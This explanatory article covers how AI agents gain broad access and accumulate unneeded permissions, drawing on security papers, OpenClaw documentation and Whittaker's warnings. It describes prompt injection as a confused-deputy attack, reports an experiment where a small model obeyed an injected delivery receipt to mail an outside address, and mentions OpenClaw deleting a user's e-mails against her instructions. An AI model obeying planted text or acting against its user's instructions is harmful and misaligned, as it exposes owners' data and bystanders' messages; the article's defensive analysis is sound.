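# Why useful AI agents are given broad access, and how that access becomes a single target

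## What does an AI agent hold when it acts for someone?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out actions towards a goal someone has set. A chatbot can run on the same model, but it only returns text, and the reader decides what to do with it. If two meetings clash, a chatbot can draft an apology, while an agent can also move one of the meetings in the calendar and send the apology itself.

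*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent as a language model combined with tools, credentials and an objective. The tools are operations that the software around the model can perform, such as searching a mailbox or running a command. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), the software gives the model a list of tools, the model writes a structured request for one of them, and the software executes the request and returns the result to the model for use in the next step. Only the software accesses the mailbox directly, and it needs a credential to do so.

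A credential is anything that proves a right of access: a password, an API key (a string that admits one program to another program's service), a login session or a token. It is distinct from the grant, which is the set of permissions behind it. Parkinson and colleagues treat a permission as one operation on one resource, such as writing to one code repository, and a grant as the decision that confers one or more permissions. The credential lets the holder use them. An agent can get its permissions from a user, who delegates some of their own, or from an organisation that gives the agent its own identity, much as it would open an account for a new employee. Either way, what people hand over falls into four kinds.

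### The operating-system account

Every program on a computer runs under an account, and the operating system checks that account to determine what the program may do. If a person starts an agent on their laptop in the ordinary way, it runs under their account, so it can read and change the same files they can. With a terminal, the window for typed commands, it can also install software, delete whole directories and start other programs.

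When an agent runs under a user's account, its access is easy to overlook because there is no separate credential to hand over or store. Instead, the operating system attaches the account's identity to the running program. Hardy wrote in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) that whoever starts a program yields their authority to it. That authority ends when the program stops and returns the next time someone starts it. The files the program can reach often include credentials for other services, because browsers and command-line tools save theirs in the user's own folders.

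Some agents also control the screen. The software takes a screenshot, the model chooses where to click or what to type, and the software sends the click or keystrokes. Such an agent can operate any open program, including those that offer no tools for agents. On macOS, for example, the owner approves screen recording and control of other programs separately.

Tools can hold this access too. Many run on small programs called tool servers, which follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. They also cite research that found MCP servers often run with broad access to their host machines. A tool presented as reading one folder may therefore run on a server that can access the whole account.

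### Logged-in browser sessions

When someone logs in to a website, the site sends the browser a cookie, a short piece of data that the browser saves in the user's profile and returns with every later request. Until the session ends, the site accepts the cookie in place of the password. An agent that controls this browser needs no credential of its own, because the browser sends the same cookie whether the agent or the user clicks, and the site generally treats both alike.

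A session also has no list of permitted operations. The agent can do anything the user could do on the site after logging in, including changing the account's settings, unless the site asks for the password again first.

The site decides how long a session lasts. Microsoft notes that a web application usually matches the session to the lifetime of the ID token, a signed record that the user has logged in. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) describes browser sessions that time out after a few hours or days. On its cloud platform, Google lets administrators make users log in again after a set period of one to 24 hours. Signing out normally ends the session at once.

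### Tokens and API keys for cloud services

A token is a string that a service issues so that software can act on an account without the password. API keys do a similar job for developers. Someone creates a key on the service's website and copies it into a configuration file. On many services, the key works until somebody deletes it or it reaches an expiry date set at the start.

The access such a string gives depends on choices someone made when creating it. GitHub, where programmers store code, offers a "classic" personal access token with a broad permission called repo. Parkinson and colleagues work out that a coding agent with this token can use about 40 tools through GitHub's MCP server, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access. GitHub also offers a fine-grained token, which the user can restrict to reading a single repository.

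Companies often prefer to give the software its own account, which Google calls a service account. The application keeps a private key, signs a request with it, and receives a token. No user has to consent, and there may be no person behind the account to notice odd activity.

When an agent acts for an individual, the token more often comes from OAuth, the standard behind the "allow this app to access your account" screens. Before OAuth, people gave the outside application their password, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form. It got overly broad access, and the owner could not limit how much or for how long. The owner could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all of them. A break-in at any one application exposed the password and everything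 it protected.

With OAuth, the application gets its own credential. For example, a user who wants an agent to manage a Google calendar gives consent as follows.

1. The application sends the user's browser to Google, with a list of the scopes it wants. An OAuth scope is a named bundle of operations that a user allows an application to perform on an account, such as reading mail.
2. The user logs in with Google directly, so the application never sees the password. Google shows the permissions that the application has requested, and the user approves or refuses them. The user can also approve only some.
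3. Google sends the browser back to the application with a one-time code. The application exchanges the code for an access token and, if it is to go on working later, a refresh token. Google's reply also lists the scopes that the user granted.
4. The application attaches the access token to each request it makes. A token for the calendar does not open the user's contacts.
5. When the access token expires, the application sends the refresh token to Google and receives a new access token. No consent screen appears, and the user need not be at the computer.

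The last step lets an agent work overnight. Google gives the example of a photo application whose server improves a picture and uploads the result while the user is offline. The server needs both tokens, and Google tells developers to store the refresh token for future use. Whoever runs the application therefore holds it, often on a company's server alongside the refresh tokens of other users. An application on a laptop has a less secure place to store the token, and Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* assumes that such programs cannot keep secrets.

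Access tokens are designed to expire quickly. The UK's Ministry of Justice, in its *Token Lifetime Policy*, refuses to extend its one-hour default because if someone stole an eight-hour token, the ministry could not revoke the user's session until the eight hours had run out. Refresh tokens last much longer. Microsoft's last 24 hours in applications that run entirely inside a web page and 90 days everywhere else, and each use brings a new refresh token along with the new access token. Microsoft ties a refresh token to one user and one application, but not to one service, so the application can use it to get access tokens for any service where it has permission.

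*Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* lists four events that end a Google refresh token: the user revokes the application's access, the token goes unused for six months, the user changes the password and the token covers Gmail, or the account exceeds its maximum number of live tokens. Google sets that maximum at 100 for each account and application, and also limits tokens to seven days for most applications still in testing. The user logs in to grant the token, but the token then works independently of that login, so signing out of the browser does not affect the agent's access. The agent can easily keep that access after finishing the job that required it.

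### Mail, chat and calendar

Agents most often reach communication accounts with an OAuth token that has mail or calendar scopes, and sometimes through a browser session. In workplace chat, an administrator may install the agent as an application for a whole team. The credential is stored on the provider's server or in a file on the user's machine.

The expiry rules for mail tokens are somewhat stricter. Under a policy announced for October 2016 in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation*, when a business user changes their password, Google revokes the tokens of applications that read the user's mailbox. A token that covers only the calendar appears to survive the change, since the 2019 list includes only Gmail scopes.

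Accounts that send and receive messages deserve their own category for two reasons. First, their messages go out in the owner's name, and colleagues tend to believe them. Second, strangers can write to them. Surapani and colleagues point out that the agent has permission to read an inbox, which is also a channel for hostile instructions. A folder of private documents is seldom such a channel.

### Whose authority is the agent using?

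The principle of least privilege, which long predates AI agents, says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) included it among their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The original passage, which Levchenko (2017) reprints in *Principles* for a university security course, gives limiting the damage from accident or error as the main reason, so the rule helps even when nobody is attacking. It also leaves fewer programs to check when someone suspects misuse.

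By that measure, the classic GitHub token is far too wide for an agent summarising the open issues in one repository. Parkinson and colleagues note that this task takes two read-only tools. But in their example, the user next asks the agent to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the request after that may concern another repository. The rule is easier to apply to a program with one fixed job than to an agent, whose job can change with every message, and this is a good part of the case for giving agents wide access.

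Ambient authority is a separate problem that concerns how a program uses its permissions. A program has it when its permissions apply automatically to whatever it does, so it never has to indicate which ones a request relies on. An agent running in its user's account or browser has ambient authority.

Hardy illustrates the risk with a story he calls "nearly true". At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user told the compiler to write debugging output to a file and gave the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the billing records.

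Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. It holds authority from more than one source and can't keep them separate, so someone can get it to use authority they lack. The compiler was meant to write statistics under its own permission and debugging output under the user's, but it couldn't tell the operating system which permission applied to each. Tymshare first added a way to switch between the two. This soon proved inadequate because some programs needed more than two authorities, as does an agent connected to a mailbox, a calendar and a code repository. Hardy favoured capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify one file and give permission to use it. The user could then have directed the compiler to the billing file only by supplying a ticket for it, which the user would not have had.

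Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives both its user's request and that material as text, with no reliable boundary between them.

Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. The comparison holds up well, though an agent can be easier to reach. The culprit at Tymshare needed an account on the machine and the name of a file, while a stranger needs only an e-mail address to put text in front of an agent that reads mail. What the stranger can then do depends on which kinds of access the agent has.

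| Kind of access | What the agent holds | What it lets the holder do |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system account | The user's identity on the machine | Read, change and delete files; run commands; install software; operate programs on the screen |
| Logged-in browser session | A session cookie | Do whatever the user can do on that site until the session ends |
| Cloud tokens and API keys | A string or a private key | Call the service within the permissions granted, with no user present |
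| Mail, chat and calendar | Usually a token, sometimes a session | Read correspondence; send messages in the owner's name; make and move appointments |

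## Why does an agent need so much access to be useful?

An agent often needs several kinds of access to run an everyday errand. At the SXSW festival in March 2025, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, gave the example of someone asking an agent to book a concert for themselves and their friends. The agent would need access to their browser, credit card details, calendar and messages, according to Jennings-Trace's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*. The table breaks the errand into steps.

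| Step | Account it touches | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a concert with enough seats left | Browser | Open web pages |
| Check which evenings are free | Calendar | Read events, or only the free and busy times |
| Ask the friends whether they can come | Messaging app | Look up contacts, send messages, read the replies |
| Buy the tickets | Ticket site and credit card | Use the logged-in session, submit the card details |
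| Note the date | Calendar | Create an event |
| Tell the friends when and where to meet | Messaging app | Send messages |

If the user withholds one of these permissions, they have to do that part of the errand themselves. Without access to the calendar, the agent has to ask which evenings are free, and without the card, it has to leave the checkout to the user. Each withheld permission makes the agent less useful, but it can still find the concert with only a browser.

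The permissions in the table are also much narrower than those Whittaker expects an agent to get. She said it would need "something that looks like root permission", root being the account on many computers that can do anything. Her reason is that Signal encrypts messages end to end, so only the devices of the people in the conversation can read them. An agent would have to read them on the device after the app has decrypted them, and Whittaker said it would do so "probably in the clear because there's no model to do that encrypted". An agent needs very little permission to send four friends a message, but a phone may have no way to grant only that permission.

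### The argument for broad access

The general case for broad access has five parts.

1. Tasks cross applications. Okta, a company that sells login and access-control software, describes an account manager who updates customer records, changes a project tracker, combines three spreadsheets, compares calendars and drafts follow-up messages. Okta's illustration of such work counts 28 steps in five applications. An agent connected to one of the five can do its share of the steps, but a person still has to carry the results to the other four.

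2. The maker cannot know in advance which tasks will come. An assistant's job can change from one message to the next, as it did for the coding agent in the earlier example, so people tend to connect services before a task calls for them.

3. An agent that works unattended needs stored tokens, such as the refresh tokens described earlier, because its user is not there to log in.

4. An agent that controls a screen gets whatever the user is logged in to. Claude in Chrome, a browser agent from the AI company Anthropic, takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and everything visible there becomes part of the conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends staying off sensitive sites and considering a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts.

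5. Many services offer only coarse permissions, and where finer ones exist, the broad one is often the default. When an administrator connects Claude to Google's services with a company credential, they can name a scope, such as read-only access to Google Drive. If they leave the field empty, Anthropic explains, the connector requests a scope called cloud-platform, which covers Google's cloud services as a whole.

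The number of possible pairs of services grows faster than the number of services, because each new service can be combined with every earlier one. A set of *n* services contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 connected services give 10 pairs and 10 give 45. This count can make the case for working across applications look stronger than it is, because not every pair is useful. Almost anyone could use a calendar with a messaging app, but they may never need to combine a calendar with a photo-printing account.

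The five parts also support different conclusions. If tasks cross applications and arrive without notice, an agent must be able to reach many systems over time. It doesn't need access to all of them at once, since the user could connect the calendar when a request first involves it. Unattended work is a better reason for standing access, meaning permission that is available all the time, because the user isn't there to grant access when the agent needs it. Even then, a job that sorts mail at night needs only the mailbox. The points about screens and coarse permissions describe how browsers and online services work today, and they would be weaker if services offered narrower permissions. The argument doesn't require keeping all the credentials in one place, though that is often the easiest way to build the product.

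### OpenClaw

OpenClaw takes this argument further than most products. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it as free, open-source software in November 2025 under the name Warelay. It was later called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. Users run it on their own computer or a rented server and give it orders by chat message. According to Okta, more than 150,000 people starred the project on GitHub, which is similar to a "like", and some bought a Mac Mini just to run it.

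OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes a central program, the Gateway, that holds the chat connections, settings and credentials. The Gateway can connect to WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, iMessage, Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams. The agent can also use a browser, the computer's files and a terminal, so a message typed on a phone can start a program on a computer at home. If the owner pairs a Mac with the Gateway, the Gateway can run commands on that machine too. OpenClaw therefore combines access to the operating-system account, browser sessions, service tokens and communication accounts.

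OpenClaw's *Security trust model* tells users that the assistant can run any command, read and write files, use network services and message anyone on the channels it can access. By default, it runs commands without asking for approval, which the document describes as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* calls this setting "YOLO mode", after the slogan "you only live once". Sandboxing, which runs a program in a closed environment to limit what it can reach, is also off by default.

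Their defaults are much stricter about who may give the agent orders. The Gateway on an ordinary computer accepts connections only from that computer. Most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and ignore the message until the owner approves. In group chats, the agent responds only if the group is on an approved list. OpenClaw's *Security* calls these defaults "conservative", which is accurate for blocking strangers. But the agent also reads web pages, e-mails and attachments, and the developers warn that any of these can carry hostile instructions, even if only the owner can message the agent. They add that standing instructions to the model have not solved prompt injection. Text from these sources can therefore still influence an agent that is free to run any command.

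The Gateway's scheduler creates jobs that keep running unattended after the chat that started them has ended, so the credentials have to remain usable too. According to a list OpenClaw published for owners checking their set-up, the WhatsApp credentials, the keys for the AI models and an optional file of other secrets are in a single hidden folder, and the Slack and Telegram tokens are usually in the settings. Programs that connect to the Gateway over the web use a shared token or password. The developers describe this as all-or-nothing access, so anyone who has the token or password can act as the owner.

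The browser is more carefully designed. By default, OpenClaw uses a browser profile separate from the owner's everyday one, so the agent starts without any logins, and the owner signs in to the sites it needs. However, OpenClaw's *Browser login + X/Twitter posting* warns that websites are more likely to flag a sandboxed browser as a bot, and it recommends using the browser on the main machine for X and other strict sites. Bot detection therefore gives the owner a reason to move the agent out of its sandbox.

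MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that does security research for the government, investigated several OpenClaw incidents and reported that a single agent had access to the whole file system, to credentials and to the network, with "no privilege boundaries or approval gates". This describes the default set-up better than the product as a whole, since owners can turn on approvals and the sandbox. They can also create one agent with full access for themselves and a read-only agent for the family. The developers concede that no set-up is "perfectly secure", and advise users to start with the smallest access that works and widen it later. This is good advice, but the default allows every command, so an owner has to change the settings to follow it.

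### Claude and the send button

Anthropic has widened its assistant's access more gradually. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Gmail* still said that Claude could search and read users' mail but could not create, send or change messages. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says Claude can now send, reply to and forward mail, delete calendar events, and share, move and trash files in Google Drive. The read-only version had been useful enough to offer to paying customers, but 9to5Google, reporting on the change, called the earlier lack of a way to send mail "a notable omission".

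Claude asks for approval before it sends anything, unless the user changes that setting. On plans for teams and large companies, the account's owners decide whether members may turn approvals off. Owners can also set limits that members cannot override. Anthropic's example is letting Claude search and summarise mail but not send it. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* advises users to leave approvals on, in case Claude misunderstands a request or follows instructions hidden in an incoming message. It also reports that OpenClaw deleted a Meta researcher's e-mails against her instructions.

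An approval prompt limits how Claude uses its access but doesn't narrow the access itself. When a user connects the account, Google's consent screen lists permission to send mail, so somebody who accepts everything on it just to get summaries has also given permission to send. Anthropic states that Claude accesses the account only when a request calls for it and retrieves the minimum it needs. If so, Claude may use very little of its access on a typical day, but its permission still covers a mailbox, a calendar and a drive full of documents.

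### Whittaker's objection and the builders' reply

Whittaker returned to the subject in an interview in Davos on 20 January 2026. She called the deeper integration of agents into devices "pretty perilous" for encrypted services, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star (*AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says*, 2026). She was worried about the context window, the text a model processes as it works. If an agent has copied private messages there, an attacker who takes control of the agent can get them without breaking any encryption.

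She described this as breaking the "blood-brain barrier" between applications and the operating system. A phone normally keeps each app's data away from the others, so a flaw in a game does not expose the owner's messages. An agent that reads across apps has to get past that separation to do its job. CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant* pairs her remarks with a case in which someone had left an agent's control page open to the internet. Anyone who found the page could link a new device to the owner's Signal account and read the messages, even though Signal's encryption was working.

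The friends in the concert example never chose to use an agent. At SXSW, Whittaker said that an agent's data would almost certainly go to a remote server for processing, so one person's decision could send the group's conversation to a company the others know nothing about. They may have picked Signal to avoid that.

Builders argue that an assistant cannot help without access. OpenClaw's developers, in their statement of the project's aims, call security "a deliberate tradeoff: strong defaults without killing capability". They want the software to stay powerful enough for real work, with risky options clearly marked and under the owner's control. Okta goes further, writing that restricting an agent to one system makes it "safe but useless" because it becomes an ordinary single-purpose app with added complexity. Okta attributes OpenClaw's success to its broad access.

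Okta supports this with what it calls 10,000 simulated attack runs, in which agents connected to more services were more useful but also easier to attack. The simulation is weak evidence, because Okta's text doesn't explain how the company staged the attacks or measured usefulness, and Okta sells products for the problem it describes.

An agent can still be useful with limited access. Claude could only read and search mail when Anthropic first connected it to Gmail, and a coding agent restricted to one repository can still fix bugs there. Okta recommends permissions that change with the task and expire soon after, rather than permanent broad access. This is one of several designs that grant agents less access.

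Whittaker and OpenClaw's developers both accept that an agent needs access to the calendar, payment card and messages to book the concert. They differ on who should decide whether the risk is worth taking. OpenClaw's developers leave that decision to the owner, which is reasonable when only the owner could be harmed. Whittaker's objection is strongest when other people's messages are involved, because the owner cannot consent on their behalf.

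### Do agents do better with more tools?

If usefulness depends on broad access, agents should fail at more tasks when they lose access. An experiment in *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) comes fairly close to testing this. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with all 32 combinations of five optional components of the software around the model, one of which was tool use. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The F1 score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 1.

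Combinations with tool use averaged 0.204 and those without it averaged 0.043, nearly four-fifths lower. Adding the other components lowered the score, from an average of 0.233 with tool use alone to 0.177 with all five components, over ten repeated runs. The tools helped because the model had to look up facts for a quiz, but that doesn't require access to anyone's mailbox. A larger model might also have handled the extra components better.

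Tools don't always help. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) had four models edit documents over a long series of requests, first by writing out the whole changed file, and separately with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. With tools, the models damaged the documents by an additional 6% on average. They made 8 to 12 tool calls per task and processed two to five times as much text. The tools were basic, and the test left out jobs that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, where tools would probably have helped most. Still, the result suggests that an agent gains little from extra access when the user can hand it the document.

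More researchers have tested the opposite change, giving a model more tools than it needs. This can hurt performance because the model has to read every tool's description before it gets to the user's request. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic's guidance in which 58 tool descriptions ran to about 55,000 word fragments, the length of a short novel. According to the same guidance, the most common errors are picking the wrong tool and filling in a tool's settings incorrectly, especially when tools have similar names.

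The drop in performance from adding tools varies widely. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) summarises 2025 tests by Kate and colleagues, in which models were given between 49 and 741 tools and their performance dropped by 7% to 85%. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), several models completed fewer tasks as the number of irrelevant tools grew. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.2 in scenarios with one tool and 62.3 in scenarios with seven, though scenarios with more tools may also be harder for other reasons. The model's score fell more with the number of turns, from 82.3 with one turn to 51.2 with seven.

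Longer tool lists don't always hurt performance. In *ToolDreamer* (2025), GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen3 performed about as well with longer lists as with 10 tools, until they reached a hard limit. Qwen3 could fit only about 50 tools, and GPT-4.1's provider accepted no more than 128. The extra tools were random and unrelated to the request, which may have made them easy to dismiss. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) found that rewriting the descriptions reduced the performance loss by 29% on average with up to 150 additional tools. Some of the trouble with long lists therefore comes from poor descriptions, and newer models may handle such lists better anyway.

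Another remedy is to choose a short list of tools for each request. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) describes a program that decides how many tools to show the model. Out of 370 tools, it showed seven on average, and the right one was among them 90.3% of the time, compared with 90.8% for a fixed list of 50. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then picked the right tool in 93.1% of cases, compared with 87.1% when the list always had five tools. The gap was wider, 76.8% to 60.9%, when the right tool was on the list but not at the top.

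A short list can leave out the tool a request needs. In a collection of 3,251 tools, a fixed list of five included the right tool slightly more often overall than the adjustable list did, 64.7% to 61.9%. But when the search ranked the right tool between sixth and twentieth, the fixed list always missed it, while the adjustable list included it 16.7% of the time. This fits the builders' point that nobody can predict which tool the next request will need. An agent seems to work best when it sees only a few tools at a time, drawn from a large collection.

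Hiding a tool from the model does not remove the permission behind it. The software can show the model seven tools while holding credentials for all 370, and an attacker who steals those credentials can use every tool. The number of tools is also a poor measure of access. A terminal is a single tool that reaches everything in the user's account, while the 40 or so GitHub tools mentioned earlier all work through one token. These experiments help a developer decide how many tools to show a model, not how many accounts to connect.

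For now, the claim that an agent with ten accounts is much more useful than one with three rests mostly on examples like the concert and on the popularity of products like OpenClaw. To settle it, someone would have to disconnect a working assistant's accounts one at a time and count the tasks that fail, which none of these experiments did.

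## How does an agent's access build up over time?

People usually give an agent access gradually, adding the calendar for one job and the code repository for another. Parkinson and colleagues warn that "individually reasonable additions can accumulate into over-entitlement". An owner who reviews each addition separately may approve them all and still end up with an agent that can do far too much.

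In the concert errand, this could happen in three ways. The user may grant too much at the start, such as permission to delete calendar events, which the errand doesn't need. They may grant permission too early, by handing over the card details before the agent has found a concert. Or they may never withdraw a permission that was right at the time, so the agent can still use the ticket site a month after the concert. Only the last case is privilege creep, meaning permission that stays usable after its last justified use.

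These problems need different fixes. Narrower permissions would keep the agent from deleting events, but they wouldn't help with the old login, which already had only the permissions the job required. Counting an agent's permissions on a given day doesn't show which fix it needs.

### Counting unneeded permissions

In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to count the three separately. They divide a job into steps and compare the permissions the agent could use just before each step with the ones the step needs. Most tests of agent security check whether a particular action was safe. An agent can pass such a test on every action while still holding permissions from work it finished long ago.

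The measures need some notation. For step *t* of a job with *T* steps:

- *A*(*t*) is the set of permissions the agent can use just before the step.
- *N*(*t*) is the set the step needs.
- *F*(*t*) is the set that this step or any later step needs.
- *B*(*t*) is the set that earlier steps needed.

In the formulas, a minus sign removes one set's permissions from another, ∩ gives the permissions two sets share, vertical bars give the number of permissions in a set, and Σ adds the counts for all the steps.

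Capability-step exposure is the number of usable permissions that each step does not need, added up over the whole job:

Σ |*A*(*t*) − *N*(*t*)|

Stale-after-use exposure counts only permissions that an earlier step needed and no remaining step will need. This is the direct measure of privilege creep:

Σ |(*A*(*t*) − *F*(*t*)) ∩ *B*(*t*)|

A permission the agent uses in the first step and again in the fifth is not stale in between, because the agent will use it again.

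Residual privilege debt is the number of permissions the agent can still use after the job has ended:

|*A*(*T* + 1)|

Yu and colleagues also count permissions that no step of the job ever needs, Σ |*A*(*t*) − *F*(1)|. Another version of the measure accounts for how long each step lasts and how risky each permission is, but somebody has to choose the risk weights. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a similar measure, authority-time, which adds up the extra authority an agent holds over the duration of a task.

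Yu and colleagues illustrate the measures with a job in which the agent reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message. Each step needs one permission. The table shows what the agent can use under three ways of granting permission, with the number of unneeded permissions in brackets.

| | Everything at the start | Added on demand and kept | Expires after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: read | Read, configure, message (2) | Read (0) | Read (0) |
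| Step 2: configure | Read, configure, message (2) | Read, configure (1) | Configure (0) |
| Step 3: message | Read, configure, message (2) | Read, configure, message (2) | Message (0) |
| Capability-step exposure | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Stale-after-use exposure | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Residual privilege debt | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Granting each permission only when the agent needs it halves the exposure, from 6 to 3. It doesn't reduce the stale exposure, because the agent still keeps the read permission two steps too long and the configure permission one step too long. If the user also grants permission to delete files, which no step needs, the exposure under the first method rises from 6 to 9 while the stale exposure stays at 3.

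The middle column also shows how an agent that needs several systems, but only one at a time, ends up with access to all of them at once. By the last step it has three permissions, and it keeps them afterwards.

### Twelve workflows and one small model

Yu and colleagues then applied the measures to 12 workflows of four to seven steps, four each in file storage, communication and cloud operations. A program, not a model, replayed a fixed list of actions under four regimes: full access to every permission listed for the workflow's field, all the permissions the task needs from the start, permissions added on demand and kept, and permissions that expire after each step. The agent could complete its work under all four. The table gives the averages. Its "too early" column shows the exposure left after subtracting permissions that were stale or never needed.

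| Regime | Capability-step exposure | Never needed | Too early | Stale after use | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 117.33 | 91.33 | 13 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Task permissions from the start | 26 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Added on demand and kept | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Expires after each step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Narrowing an agent's permissions from full access to what its task requires removes almost four-fifths of the exposure, so a company that starts with full access gains most by doing this. But the stale exposure is 13 in all three regimes that keep permissions, so the company could make this cut and still have as much privilege creep as before.

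These figures follow from the design of the workflows. Every step needs one permission, and no workflow needs the same permission twice. A workflow of *n* steps therefore has a stale exposure of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 under any regime that keeps permissions, or 6 for four steps and 21 for seven. Equal numbers of workflows with four, five, six and seven steps average exactly 13. By the same formula, a 20-step job would reach 190. Stale exposure probably grows more slowly in real jobs, since a coding agent may need permission to read files from its first step to its last. The 91.33 for permissions never needed depends on how many spare permissions the paper lists. The replay shows that the measures work as intended, but it can't show how much unneeded access real agents hold.

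In a second test, a model controlled the agent. Qwen2 7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had to read a message, draft another, send it and archive the original in a simulated mail job. In half of the 24 runs, a delivery receipt arrived after the message had gone out, containing an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to do so in all 12 of these runs. The second message went out in all nine runs where the agent had kept its permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. The model completed the required steps in all 24 runs, including archiving the original after the second send was refused.

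This is one case rather than 12, because repeated runs of the same set-up produced the same sequence of actions. A larger model might have ignored the receipt. The timing of the attack also favoured the step-by-step regime, because the permission to send had just expired. Hostile text in the first e-mail would have reached the model before the sending step and might have changed the approved message itself. The software mostly checks which permission an action uses, not the message's content or recipient.

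The step-by-step regime also has the advantage that the permission needed for each step is specified for it, so the paper describes it as an upper bound. In real software, a person or program would have to work this out while the job is running.

One answer is to write some of the rules in advance. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that has to pass a new timeout setting from one file to another. It starts with access to the first file, its test and the program that runs the test. When it asks for the second file, the software grants access under an existing rule and withdraws it once that part of the work is done. When the agent asks to read unrelated notes on packaging, it gets no new access. This works because a developer foresaw that the agent might need the second file, but a personal assistant's next request is much harder to foresee.

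### How much do real applications request?

An agent that connects to a company's mail often asks for permissions through OAuth, as other outside applications do, so those applications give some idea of how much access developers seek. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 8,000 applications for Microsoft 365, the office suite that includes Outlook and Teams. They could get both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Each of these requested between 1 and 32 of the more than 300 available permissions. About a fifth of the AI meeting assistants requested more than 10.

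Microsoft distinguishes between delegated permissions, which limit an application to what the signed-in user can access, and application permissions, which can cover the whole organisation with nobody signed in. An administrator usually has to approve application permissions. Vacation Tracker, a leave-booking program, has one that lets it change every employee's calendar events. Officely, a desk-booking service, requests permission to add or remove people in any of the organisation's chats and to delete any message. The project-management service monday.com requests permission to change how every user proves their identity when logging in.

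Longo and colleagues looked for unusual requests by sorting the applications into 24 groups based on their descriptions and comparing each with its group using three statistical methods. All three flagged 139 applications, or 13%. They examined eight of these by hand and report that six had permissions that looked excessive or hard to justify, though they clearly fault only four in their accounts of the individual applications. Of the others, TeamOrgChart requested too little access for its advertised functions. Brochesia, a support tool for on-site workers, had limited its access to the team that installed it, which is good practice but rare enough to look odd.

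The method also misses excessive requests that are common among similar applications. Two notification tools, HubSpot and Applauz, ask to read conversations in Teams, but neither stood out because many notification tools ask for the same access. The 13% is therefore a rate of unusual requests, and the rate of excessive ones could be higher or lower. Longo and colleagues also measured only the access that applications request, not how they use it.

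Li, Tian and Jin (2026), in *OAuthHub*, installed 62 applications from Google's marketplace for its office products and compared the data each one requested with what it seemed to need, judging by its description. They concluded that 50 of them, or 81%, requested more than they needed. The figure is fairly rough, because a description may leave out features that need more data, and the researchers were also building a tool to limit such access. Some of the excess arises because Google's permissions are broad. A travel application may only need flight confirmations, but Gmail offers no permission narrower than reading all the user's mail.

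Li and colleagues also found that seven of the 62 applications needed their access only once, during installation, and 36 only when the user did something, such as saving a diagram. The other 19 needed it on a schedule, like a digital photo frame that collects new pictures every day. So 43 of the 62 didn't need access while the user was away, but their developers could use it at any time. That proportion may well be lower for AI agents, since many people want an agent so that it can work while they are away.

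Developers also grant too much access to software they wrote themselves. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) compared the source code of 789 open-source applications with the permissions their developers had given them on AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small programs on demand, and found that 47.7% had permissions their code did not need. In one task-management application, five small programs shared six database permissions although each needed only one, so the program that listed the tasks could also delete them.

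A common cause of excess access is the wildcard, a symbol that stands for every operation of a certain kind. A developer who writes "s3:*" grants all 106 operations of Amazon's file storage service in a few keystrokes, while looking up the operations the agent needs takes much longer.

A grant of access can also widen after the developer makes it. Amazon offers ready-made sets of permissions and sometimes changes them. In December 2021, it accidentally added permission to read stored files to a set meant to allow access only to information about those files. Developers who use such a set don't control its contents, so their application's access can grow without them changing anything.

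*SkillScope* (2026) has the largest count for agents themselves. It covers 68,312 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent, and reports that its own automated tool confirmed over-privilege in 6,590 of them, just under 10%. The percentages from these studies can't be ranked because each team tested for excess access differently, but every team found it in a sizeable share of what it examined.

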